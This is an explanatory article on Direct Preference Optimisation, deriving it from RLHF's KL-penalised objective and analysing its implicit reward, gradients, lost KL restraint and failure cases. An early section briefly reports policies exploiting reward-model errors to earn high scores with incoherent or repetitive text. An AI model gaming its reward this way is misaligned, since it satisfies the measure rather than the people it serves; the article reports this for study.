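# Direct Preference Optimisation: how it replaces reward-model RLHF, and why it fails on near-deterministic preferences

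## What was DPO designed to replace?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each recording which of two answers a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to achieve, with less computation, what developers had until then done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer fits a separate model to score answers as the judges would, then trains the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its starting point. DPO drops the scoring model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a single loss much like an ordinary classifier's. But when one answer wins every comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as the language model moves further from its starting point, and the penalty meant to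 keep it close stops working.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the response as a whole:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

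In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated a language model as a policy, written π. The situation is the prompt x, and the action is the complete response y, which consists of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on.

The probability of any particular long response is minute. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

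A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect examples of good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in this step for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers then keep training one copy of the fine-tuned model and freeze another. The frozen copy is called the reference policy, π_ref, and later training should not move the first copy too far from it.

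### From comparisons to rewards

Good example answers are expensive to write, and Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggle to grade answers consistently on an absolute scale. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled as preferred (y_w, for "winner") and the other as rejected (y_l, for "loser"). Labellers often rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

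Judges disagree, even trained ones. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It makes sense, then, to speak of a preference probability, the chance that a judge prefers one response to another, and to look for scores that would produce it. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952 and closely related to the rating system in chess. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two rewards:

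p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%. A reward difference of 2 gives 88%, equivalent to a lead of about 350 Elo points in chess.

Inverting the formula gives the difference in rewards for a given probability p as ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of p. A probability of 88% requires a difference of about 2, 98% requires about 4, and 99.9% requires almost 7. No finite difference gives 100%.

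The rate at which judges at large prefer y_w, its win rate in the dataset, and the win rate implied by a fitted model can all differ. For example, judges might prefer y_w 88% of the time, while a dataset with one label for that pair records a win rate of 100%. The fitted model's rate may match neither.

To find the rewards, developers train a reward model: usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair the loss is

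−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead. The loss is then 0.13. With a tie it is 0.69, and with the preferred response 2 points behind it is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. Statisticians would recognise this as logistic regression, with the label as the outcome and the reward difference as the predictor.

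The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero. The derivation of DPO relies on the fact that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

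### Reward minus a penalty

A reward model only scores responses, so the last stage of RLHF trains the policy to write responses that score well. Training the policy only to maximise the reward works badly, because the reward model was trained on certain kinds of text and its scores are unreliable on others. With enough optimisation, the policy starts producing text that the reward model scores unreliably, because some of the highest scores go to such text. Ziegler and colleagues report that a policy trained only to maximise a reward for positive sentiment would produce incoherent text.

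RLHF therefore maximises the reward minus a charge for leaving the reference policy:

average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

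In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0. A policy that answers A 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The table gives the objective for this policy and two others.

| Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
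|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.93 |

With β = 1, the best policy answers A about 88% of the time and B about 12%. The 88% matches the preference probability because this example uses β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses A and B equally often. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so light that the best policy answers A almost every time.

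The size of the penalty depends as much on the reference policy's probabilities as on β. If π_ref had given A a probability of 1 in 1,000, a complete switch to A would have a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At β = 1, the penalty would be more than three times the 2 points of reward. The penalty is therefore largest for moving towards text that the reference policy would almost never produce, and gibberish that gets a high score from the reward model is usually text of this sort.

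Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justify the penalty as a guard against reward-model errors, though the protection is imperfect. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained models on questions and answers from the StackExchange websites. Some of the policies learned to repeat their answers, and several further attempts did not fix the problem.

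### How PPO does the training

The objective is awkward to optimise because a response is a string of discrete tokens drawn at random, so gradients cannot be backpropagated from the reward through the response to the policy's parameters. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, which needs only samples and their scores. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In each round, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. The KL penalty is calculated from the difference between the current policy's and the reference policy's log-probabilities for the same tokens. Implementations commonly apply this penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last one. A separate critic network predicts how much reward will follow from each point in a response. PPO then makes a token more probable in its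 context if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if it led to less.

PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has changed by more than a small set fraction within a round, pushing it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent version, but small steps can still add up to a large change over many rounds. The KL penalty, which is easily confused with clipping, discourages the policy from moving far from the fixed reference policy throughout training.

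### The costs that motivated DPO

The RLHF pipeline worked. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model some ten times larger that had only supervised training. Rafailov and colleagues had little reason to change the objective, but they wanted to remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning used to optimise it.

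PPO keeps at least four models in memory: the policy and the critic, which are trained, and the reward model and the reference policy, which stay frozen. Santacroce and colleagues put the total at more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 220 gigabytes, nearly three times the capacity of one of their 80-gigabyte processors, and they decided against running the full version.

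PPO also has to generate fresh responses in every round, one token at a time, whereas supervised training uses existing text and can process all its tokens in parallel. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68% of RLHF's running time, though the share varies a good deal with the set-up. In the PPO run that *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) timed, a typical step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generation, 160 for updating the policy and 151 for updating the critic. Keeping an already trained critic frozen cut the step to 421 seconds.

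PPO also takes tuning effort, which is harder to measure than memory or running time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) described PPO for language models as sensitive to its settings and prone to repeated failure. They also found the reward curve a poor guide to whether a run was healthy, and recommended watching response length and the divergence from the supervised model instead. Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, so they adjusted β during some runs to reach a chosen distance. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion parameters throughout.

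Newer algorithms have since reduced some of these requirements. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several reinforcement-learning algorithms that do not use a critic. GRPO, one of the best known, instead compares several responses to the same prompt with each other. It therefore needs one fewer model, but it still requires sampling several responses per prompt, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out.

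In spring 2023, the costs of RLHF kept many groups out. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many were struggling to build open versions of the pipeline, and that most openly available "aligned" models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The expensive part of the pipeline is also indirect. Reward modelling turns preference pairs into rewards, and reinforcement learning turns those rewards into a policy, with no new human judgement added between the two stages. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the stages could be merged, so that a developer could go from the pairs to the policy in one step and still optimise the same objective.

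## How does DPO turn two training stages into one loss?

Rafailov and colleagues could merge reward modelling and reinforcement learning because, for any reward, a short formula gives the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives the reward under which a given policy is optimal. A developer can therefore write the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy and train it directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

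### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt x, suppose that the reward of every response is known, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, just as the expected reward is, so the whole objective fits into one sum (Σ runs over all possible responses y):

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

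Because r is the same as β ln e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) × ln(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)))

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression π_ref × e^(r/β). The obstacle is that π_ref × e^(r/β), added up over all responses, does not come to 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing by the total turns it into one:

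Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising constant, also known as the partition function. Writing Z(x) × π* in place of π_ref × e^(r/β) and taking ln Z(x) out of the sum gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π. The only way to raise J is to shrink KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. That fact, Gibbs' inequality, follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds with equality only at t = 1:

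−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π ln(π*/π) ≤ Σ π (π*/π − 1) = Σ π* − Σ π = 0

So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β ln Z(x). Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with β = 1:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × e^r | π* | ln(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
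| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |
| Total | 1.0 | | Z = 3.78 | 1.00 | |

The best policy favours B but still answers A more than a third of the time, because the reference policy did so half the time. Its score is ln 3.78, or 1.33. Staying at the reference policy scores 1.10, and always answering B scores only 0.80, because the penalty then outweighs the extra reward. At β = 0.1 the best policy would answer B more than 99.99% of the time. At β = 10 it would be (0.49, 0.33, 0.18), close to the reference. For the earlier example with two equally likely responses and rewards of 2 and 0, the same formula gives e²/(e² + 1), which is the 88% stated there.

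None of this was new in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for the formula. The formula is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible 200-token responses, and even a rough estimate of the sum takes a lot of compute.

### Solving for the reward

The new step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

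r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, and still out of reach. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. Their rewards therefore contain the same β ln Z(x), which disappears on subtraction:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β ln(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β ln(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

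Four log-probabilities remain, and a language model can compute the log-probability of an existing text in one pass. Z(x) would not cancel if the two responses answered different prompts, because each prompt has its own Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues show that it also cancels for rankings of more than two responses. They derive this version from the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to full rankings.

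The equation describes π*, the policy that is optimal for the true reward, which nobody has. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place. Any policy π then comes with a reward of its own, the implicit reward:

implicit reward of y = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference policy is, and a negative one if it is less likely. RLHF first fits a reward to the preference labels, then optimises a policy under that reward. DPO directly fits the policy whose implicit reward best explains the labels. That policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so DPO doesn't need a second stage.

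### The loss on one preference pair

The quantity that matters for a preference pair is the log-ratio gap, h:

h = ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The difference between the two implicit rewards is βh, the preference probability implied by the policy is σ(βh), and the loss is the same as a reward model's with βh in place of the reward difference:

loss = −ln σ(βh)

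Here is a pair at some point during training, with β = 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −40 | −38 |
| Policy log-probability | −39 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gap is h = 1 − (−3) = 4, so βh = 0.4. The implied preference probability is σ(0.4) = 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so for every pair the log-ratios are zero, the implied preference probability is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. This is true however strongly the reference policy favours one response over the other.

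In this example the reference policy was about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and the trained policy is about seven times as likely to write the preferred one. The odds have changed by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, but the implied preference has moved only from 50% to 60% because β is small. To imply a preference of 88%, h would have to reach 20, which means changing the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million. Spread over many tokens, this is a modest change. If each response had 200 tokens, it would be enough for every token of the preferred response to become about 5% more probable and every token of the rejected one about 5% less.

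In each training step, the policy processes a batch of prompts, each with its two responses, and the program adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. It does the same with the reference policy, computes h and the loss for each pair, and updates the policy's parameters by backpropagation. Neither model generates any text. Lambert shows that the loss takes four lines of code. Because the reference policy never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and then remove it from memory. Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

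Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Ideally, the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, but public datasets often contain responses from a different model that is unavailable. In that case, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses alone and used it as the reference policy, to bring the policy closer to the responses in the dataset.

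### Does the substitution restrict the reward?

A separate reward model can give any score to any response, but the implicit reward must take the form β ln(π/π_ref), where π is a probability distribution. This looks like a restriction. In the three-response example, the original rewards were 1, 2 and 0, while the optimal policy's implicit rewards, in the last column of the table, are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. No policy has implicit rewards of exactly 1, 2 and 0, because it would have to make the first two responses more probable without making the third less probable, and probabilities must sum to 1.

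Rafailov and colleagues showed that nothing relevant is lost. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, because preferences depend only on differences between rewards. They also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each π_ref × e^(r/β) and their total, Z(x), by e^(f(x)/β), so the ratio doesn't change. For example, rewards of 11, 12 and 10 would lead to the same policy as the one in the table.

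Their theorem is that every such class of rewards contains one of the form β ln(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. The proof subtracts β ln Z(x) from any reward r with optimal policy π*. The result is equivalent to r because β ln Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and it equals β ln(π*/π_ref) by the inverted formula. In the example, β ln Z is 1.33, so each implicit reward is 1.33 lower than the original.

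Each class also contains only one such reward. If two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), then π′ would equal π × e^(f(x)/β). Both policies' probabilities add up to 1 for each prompt x, so e^(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. Requiring the reward to come from a probability distribution therefore leaves exactly one reward in every class.

The relation also holds in the other direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a lemma that any policy is the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward, as long as it gives zero probability to every response that has zero probability under the reference policy. Since this is true of good and bad policies at any stage of training, a policy's optimality under its implicit reward is no evidence that the reward resembles what the judges wanted.

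DPO does not recover the level of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which an operator either keeps or replaces an engine, in a "low" or a "high" state that stands in for a prompt. With β = 0.5, keeping the engine has a true reward of 1.0 in the low state and 0.2 in the high state, and the implicit rewards are 0.24 and 0.30. The reward differences within each state are exact, but the implicit rewards are shifted from the true ones by −0.76 in the low state and +0.10 in the high state, which reverses the order of the two "keep" rewards. Implicit rewards can therefore rank answers to one prompt, but comparing them across prompts is meaningless. RLHF has the same limitation if its reward model learned only from preference pairs.

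### What a training step changes

The derivative of −ln σ(z) is −σ(−z), so by the chain rule the loss changes with the gap at a rate of −β σ(−βh). The reference policy is frozen, and only the policy's own log-probabilities depend on the parameters. The gradient of the loss for one pair is therefore

−β × σ(−βh) × [gradient of ln π(y_w | x) − gradient of ln π(y_l | x)]

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. The bracket makes it push the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−βh) is a weight between 0 and 1, and it equals one minus the preference probability that the policy implies. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get a large weight, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get very little. (In one appendix, the paper of Rafailov and colleagues has the two responses swapped inside σ, which would do the reverse.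 The gradient in the main text is correct.)

| h, at β = 0.1 | Implied preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without the weight. Their comparison method, unlikelihood training, raised the log-probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote "when" dozens of times in a row. They kept the method in their simplest experiment, on the sentiment of film reviews, but dropped it from the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its answers were mostly meaningless. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, which fits the formula. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight the method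 can keep lowering the rejected response's log-probability for ever at full strength, whereas the weight reduces this push as the gap between the two responses grows.

The weight is also the only part of the gradient that depends on the reference policy, so removing it leaves the reference policy with no role in training except as the starting point. The failed experiment therefore made two changes at once, and it can't show how much of the damage came from treating all pairs alike and how much from having no reference.

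Because the weight depends on h, it measures progress since the start of training, not whether the policy now prefers the right answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this by writing the weight as a function of the policy's margin between the two responses minus the reference policy's margin. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one, and training has brought them to −50 and −48. Then h is 20 and the weight has fallen to 0.12, although the policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response. This is consistent with the theory, since a heavy KL penalty can justify leaving a good but improbable response improbable, but it may be unwelcome to someone who only wants the policy to write the better answer.

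### What "closed form" covers

The closed-form solution that DPO is known for is a formula for the optimal policy given a reward. No formula turns a set of preference pairs into the parameters of a language model, so DPO finds the policy by gradient descent, starting from a copy of the reference policy and lowering the loss in many small steps. Even ordinary logistic regression, with a handful of parameters, generally has to be fitted iteratively.

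The formula is also little help for generating text. Sampling from π* one token at a time would require summing π_ref × e^(r/β) over every possible continuation after each candidate token, and those sums are as intractable as Z(x).

A DPO run does not necessarily reach the exact optimum. It stops when its training budget ends or its gradients become too small to matter, and where it stops depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of passes over the data, as well as on β. Lambert writes in the textbook that DPO "steps exactly to the solution set by the β term", and concludes that β fixes the distance from the reference policy, but this describes the minimum of the loss in the ideal case.

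In the gradient, β appears twice, inside the weight and as a multiplier in front. At the start of training, when h = 0, the loss changes with h at a rate of exactly −β/2, so with plain gradient descent, making β ten times smaller also makes the first steps ten times smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured this effect by training a model with 4 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using the same learning rate throughout and five random seeds for each value of β. The size of the first gradients was proportional to β to within about 2%.

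If β simply set the strength of the KL penalty, the smallest β should have let the policy move furthest. Instead, the policies with very small β barely left the reference. The divergence was largest at β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83 per token, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by supposing that training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient with respect to h falls below some tolerance τ. Setting β σ(−βh) equal to τ and solving for h gives

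h = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

When β is below 2τ, the gradient starts below the tolerance, so the policy doesn't move. The gap peaks when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. The fitted value of τ for these runs was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near β = 0.003.

For most users, the practical consequences are limited. The usual values of β, around 0.1, would lie far to the right of that peak, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Most developers also use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients and hide much of the effect, though Kruzhilov found it again with AdamW at very small β. The result still undermines the idea that a given β corresponds to a given distance from the reference policy.

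### What became of the KL penalty

In RLHF, β multiplies a divergence that the training program estimates from the policy's own responses. The DPO loss has no divergence term. In it, β only multiplies h, which involves only the two responses in a training pair. The loss depends only on the product βh, so a run with β = 0.1 and h = 4 on every pair has the same loss, 0.51, as one with β = 0.01 and h = 40. Kruzhilov found pairs of real runs whose loss curves were almost identical but whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

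The multiplier β also reflects how noisy the judges are. In the Bradley–Terry model, one extra point of reward adds exactly one to the log-odds. Kruzhilov notes that if the judges are noisier than that, β in the DPO loss equals the weight of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the noise. A developer who adjusts β is adjusting both, and the loss can't separate them.

Even at a fixed β, the loss on a pair does not determine how far the policy has moved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. In the worked example, policy log-probabilities of −49 and −51 would give the same h of 4 as −39 and −41, but the preferred response would be about 8,000 times less probable than under the reference policy.

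The probability taken from both responses has to go somewhere. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, consider a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a dataset with a single pair in which B beats A. Nobody has compared C with anything. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | A | B | C | h | KL divergence from π_ref |
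|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Second policy | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.42 |

Both policies have the same loss at every β. One has moved probability from A to B, as the label suggests. The other gives most of its probability to a response that no judge has seen, and its divergence is more than three times as large. Im and colleagues trace the problem to the cancellation of Z(x), the only term that linked the two responses in a pair to all the others. Without it, nothing in the loss keeps the pair's total probability steady.

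An ordinary KL penalty would distinguish the two policies, but it has to be computed from samples. As Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data*, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over responses generated by the current policy, and DPO never samples from that policy. Any restraint the DPO loss imposes applies to the responses in the dataset. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares the KL penalty with an offline restraint of this kind, the squared log-ratio gap averaged over a dataset. The two have equivalent gradients if the pairs come from the current policy. With pairs from a fixed dataset they can differ, and in one small example the squared gap has several minima, some of them far from the reference policy.

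Developers can still measure the divergence separately. Rafailov and colleagues did so every 100 steps in their sentiment experiment by generating responses to test prompts. But this check is not standard. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, records the loss, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses, the margin between those rewards, and the share of pairs ranked correctly (the accuracy), but not the KL divergence. It computes these metrics on the training pairs or on held-out pairs of the same kind, and the two policies in the table would have the same margin and accuracy.

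Song and colleagues sampled from DPO models after one pass of training on a Reddit summarisation dataset, and measured divergences of about 45 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long. A divergence of 45 means that a typical summary from the smaller model was e⁴⁵ times, or more than 10¹⁹ times, as probable under the trained policy as under the reference.

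## When do DPO and RLHF give the same policy?

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived this by assuming that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward model fits those judges perfectly, and that the policy can be any probability distribution. The assumption about the judges is unnecessary, but the equivalence does require a reward loss with a finite minimiser, a policy that can express the resulting reward, and comparisons that cover the responses the policy can write.

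Limits on the policy and gaps in the comparison data can make DPO and RLHF give different policies even when preferences are soft, meaning that the weaker response sometimes wins. These problems are therefore separate from the failure that occurs when one response always wins.

### The best reward must be finite

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) gives the most general version of the result. Its Proposition 4 assumes only that some finite reward function minimises the reward-model loss. The policy that RLHF derives from that reward then also minimises the DPO loss, whether or not the judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

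To prove this, let π_r be the policy that maximises r minus the KL penalty, for any reward r. By the derivation of DPO, the reward loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r. Suppose that r minimises the reward loss but some other policy π′ has a lower DPO loss than π_r. The implicit reward of π′ would then have a lower reward loss than r, a contradiction. The same argument works in the other direction. The proof uses the Bradley–Terry formula only to define the loss function, and doesn't assume that people's judgements follow it.

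Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal, so RLHF and DPO both leave the policy at the reference.

Assuming a finite minimiser excludes data for which the loss keeps falling as some reward goes to infinity. This happens, for example, when one response wins every comparison.

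*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum also gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose that β = 1, that judges prefer y_w 88% of the time (a reward difference of 2), and that the reference policy is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to write y_l as y_w. The RLHF optimum is then still e², or about seven, times as likely to write y_l. But the DPO loss is lowest at h = 2, which gives the same policy. The paper's formulas for the RLHF optimum imply this too, so its condition determines whether the shared optimum favours the preferred response, not whether the two optima differ.

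They also argue that DPO's gradients are small when the reference policy is badly misaligned. But at the start of training, the gradient's weight is one half for every pair, whatever the reference policy. Their remedy adds a constraint in favour of the preferred response. This may well suit a developer who wants that response to be the more probable one, but it changes the objective.

### The policy must be able to express the reward

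Proposition 4 assumes that DPO can reach the optimal policy for any reward. A language model uses the same limited set of parameters for every prompt and response, so raising the probability of one response can change the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what DPO does when none of the available policies has an implicit reward that matches the true one.

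They assume unlimited labels from judges who do follow the Bradley–Terry model. For one pair of responses, the average DPO loss is then the sum of two terms. One measures the judges' own inconsistency, which training cannot change. The other is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one that the policy implies. Over a whole dataset, DPO therefore minimises

sum over pairs of n × KL(true preference probability ‖ implied preference probability)

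where n is the number of times judges compared that pair. This is a projection: DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, with distance weighted by how often each pair came up. If some policy fits every pair exactly, all the terms are zero and the weights have no effect. If none does, the weights decide which pairs DPO fits well and which it sacrifices.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and a single parameter, θ. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising θ favours response 1 at the expense of response 2. Here is what each comparison calls for at β = 10:

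| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | θ that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | βθ | 0.10 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −βθ | −0.20 |

No value of θ fits all three. If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 heavily outnumber the rest, DPO settles near θ = 0.1. That correctly makes response 1 more probable than response 3, but policies in this family can only do so by taking probability from response 2.

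RLHF avoids this because its separate reward model isn't tied to θ. The reward model can represent rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly, so the number of comparisons per pair makes no difference. The second stage then optimises θ under those rewards, which gives a value of about −0.05.

| Policy | θ | Probability of response 1 | Probability of response 2 (best) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
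| RLHF | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| DPO, pair 1 and 3 ten times as common | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| DPO, pair 1 and 3 dominating | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

With balanced comparisons, DPO almost matches RLHF. But when judges compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, θ is positive and training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. More labels in the same proportions or a better optimiser would not help, because this policy is the true minimum of the loss. The preferences here are far from deterministic, since response 1 beats response 3 only 73% of the time.

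The policies in the table move little because β = 10 keeps them close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues rely on a large β for their general analysis, which treats the implicit reward as a linear function of the parameters. In this example, the problem gets worse at β = 0.1, which is about the usual value. With the same lopsided comparisons, DPO ends at θ = 10 and produces response 1 almost every time, for a reward of about 1, while RLHF ends near θ = −20 and produces response 2 almost every time, for a reward of about 2.

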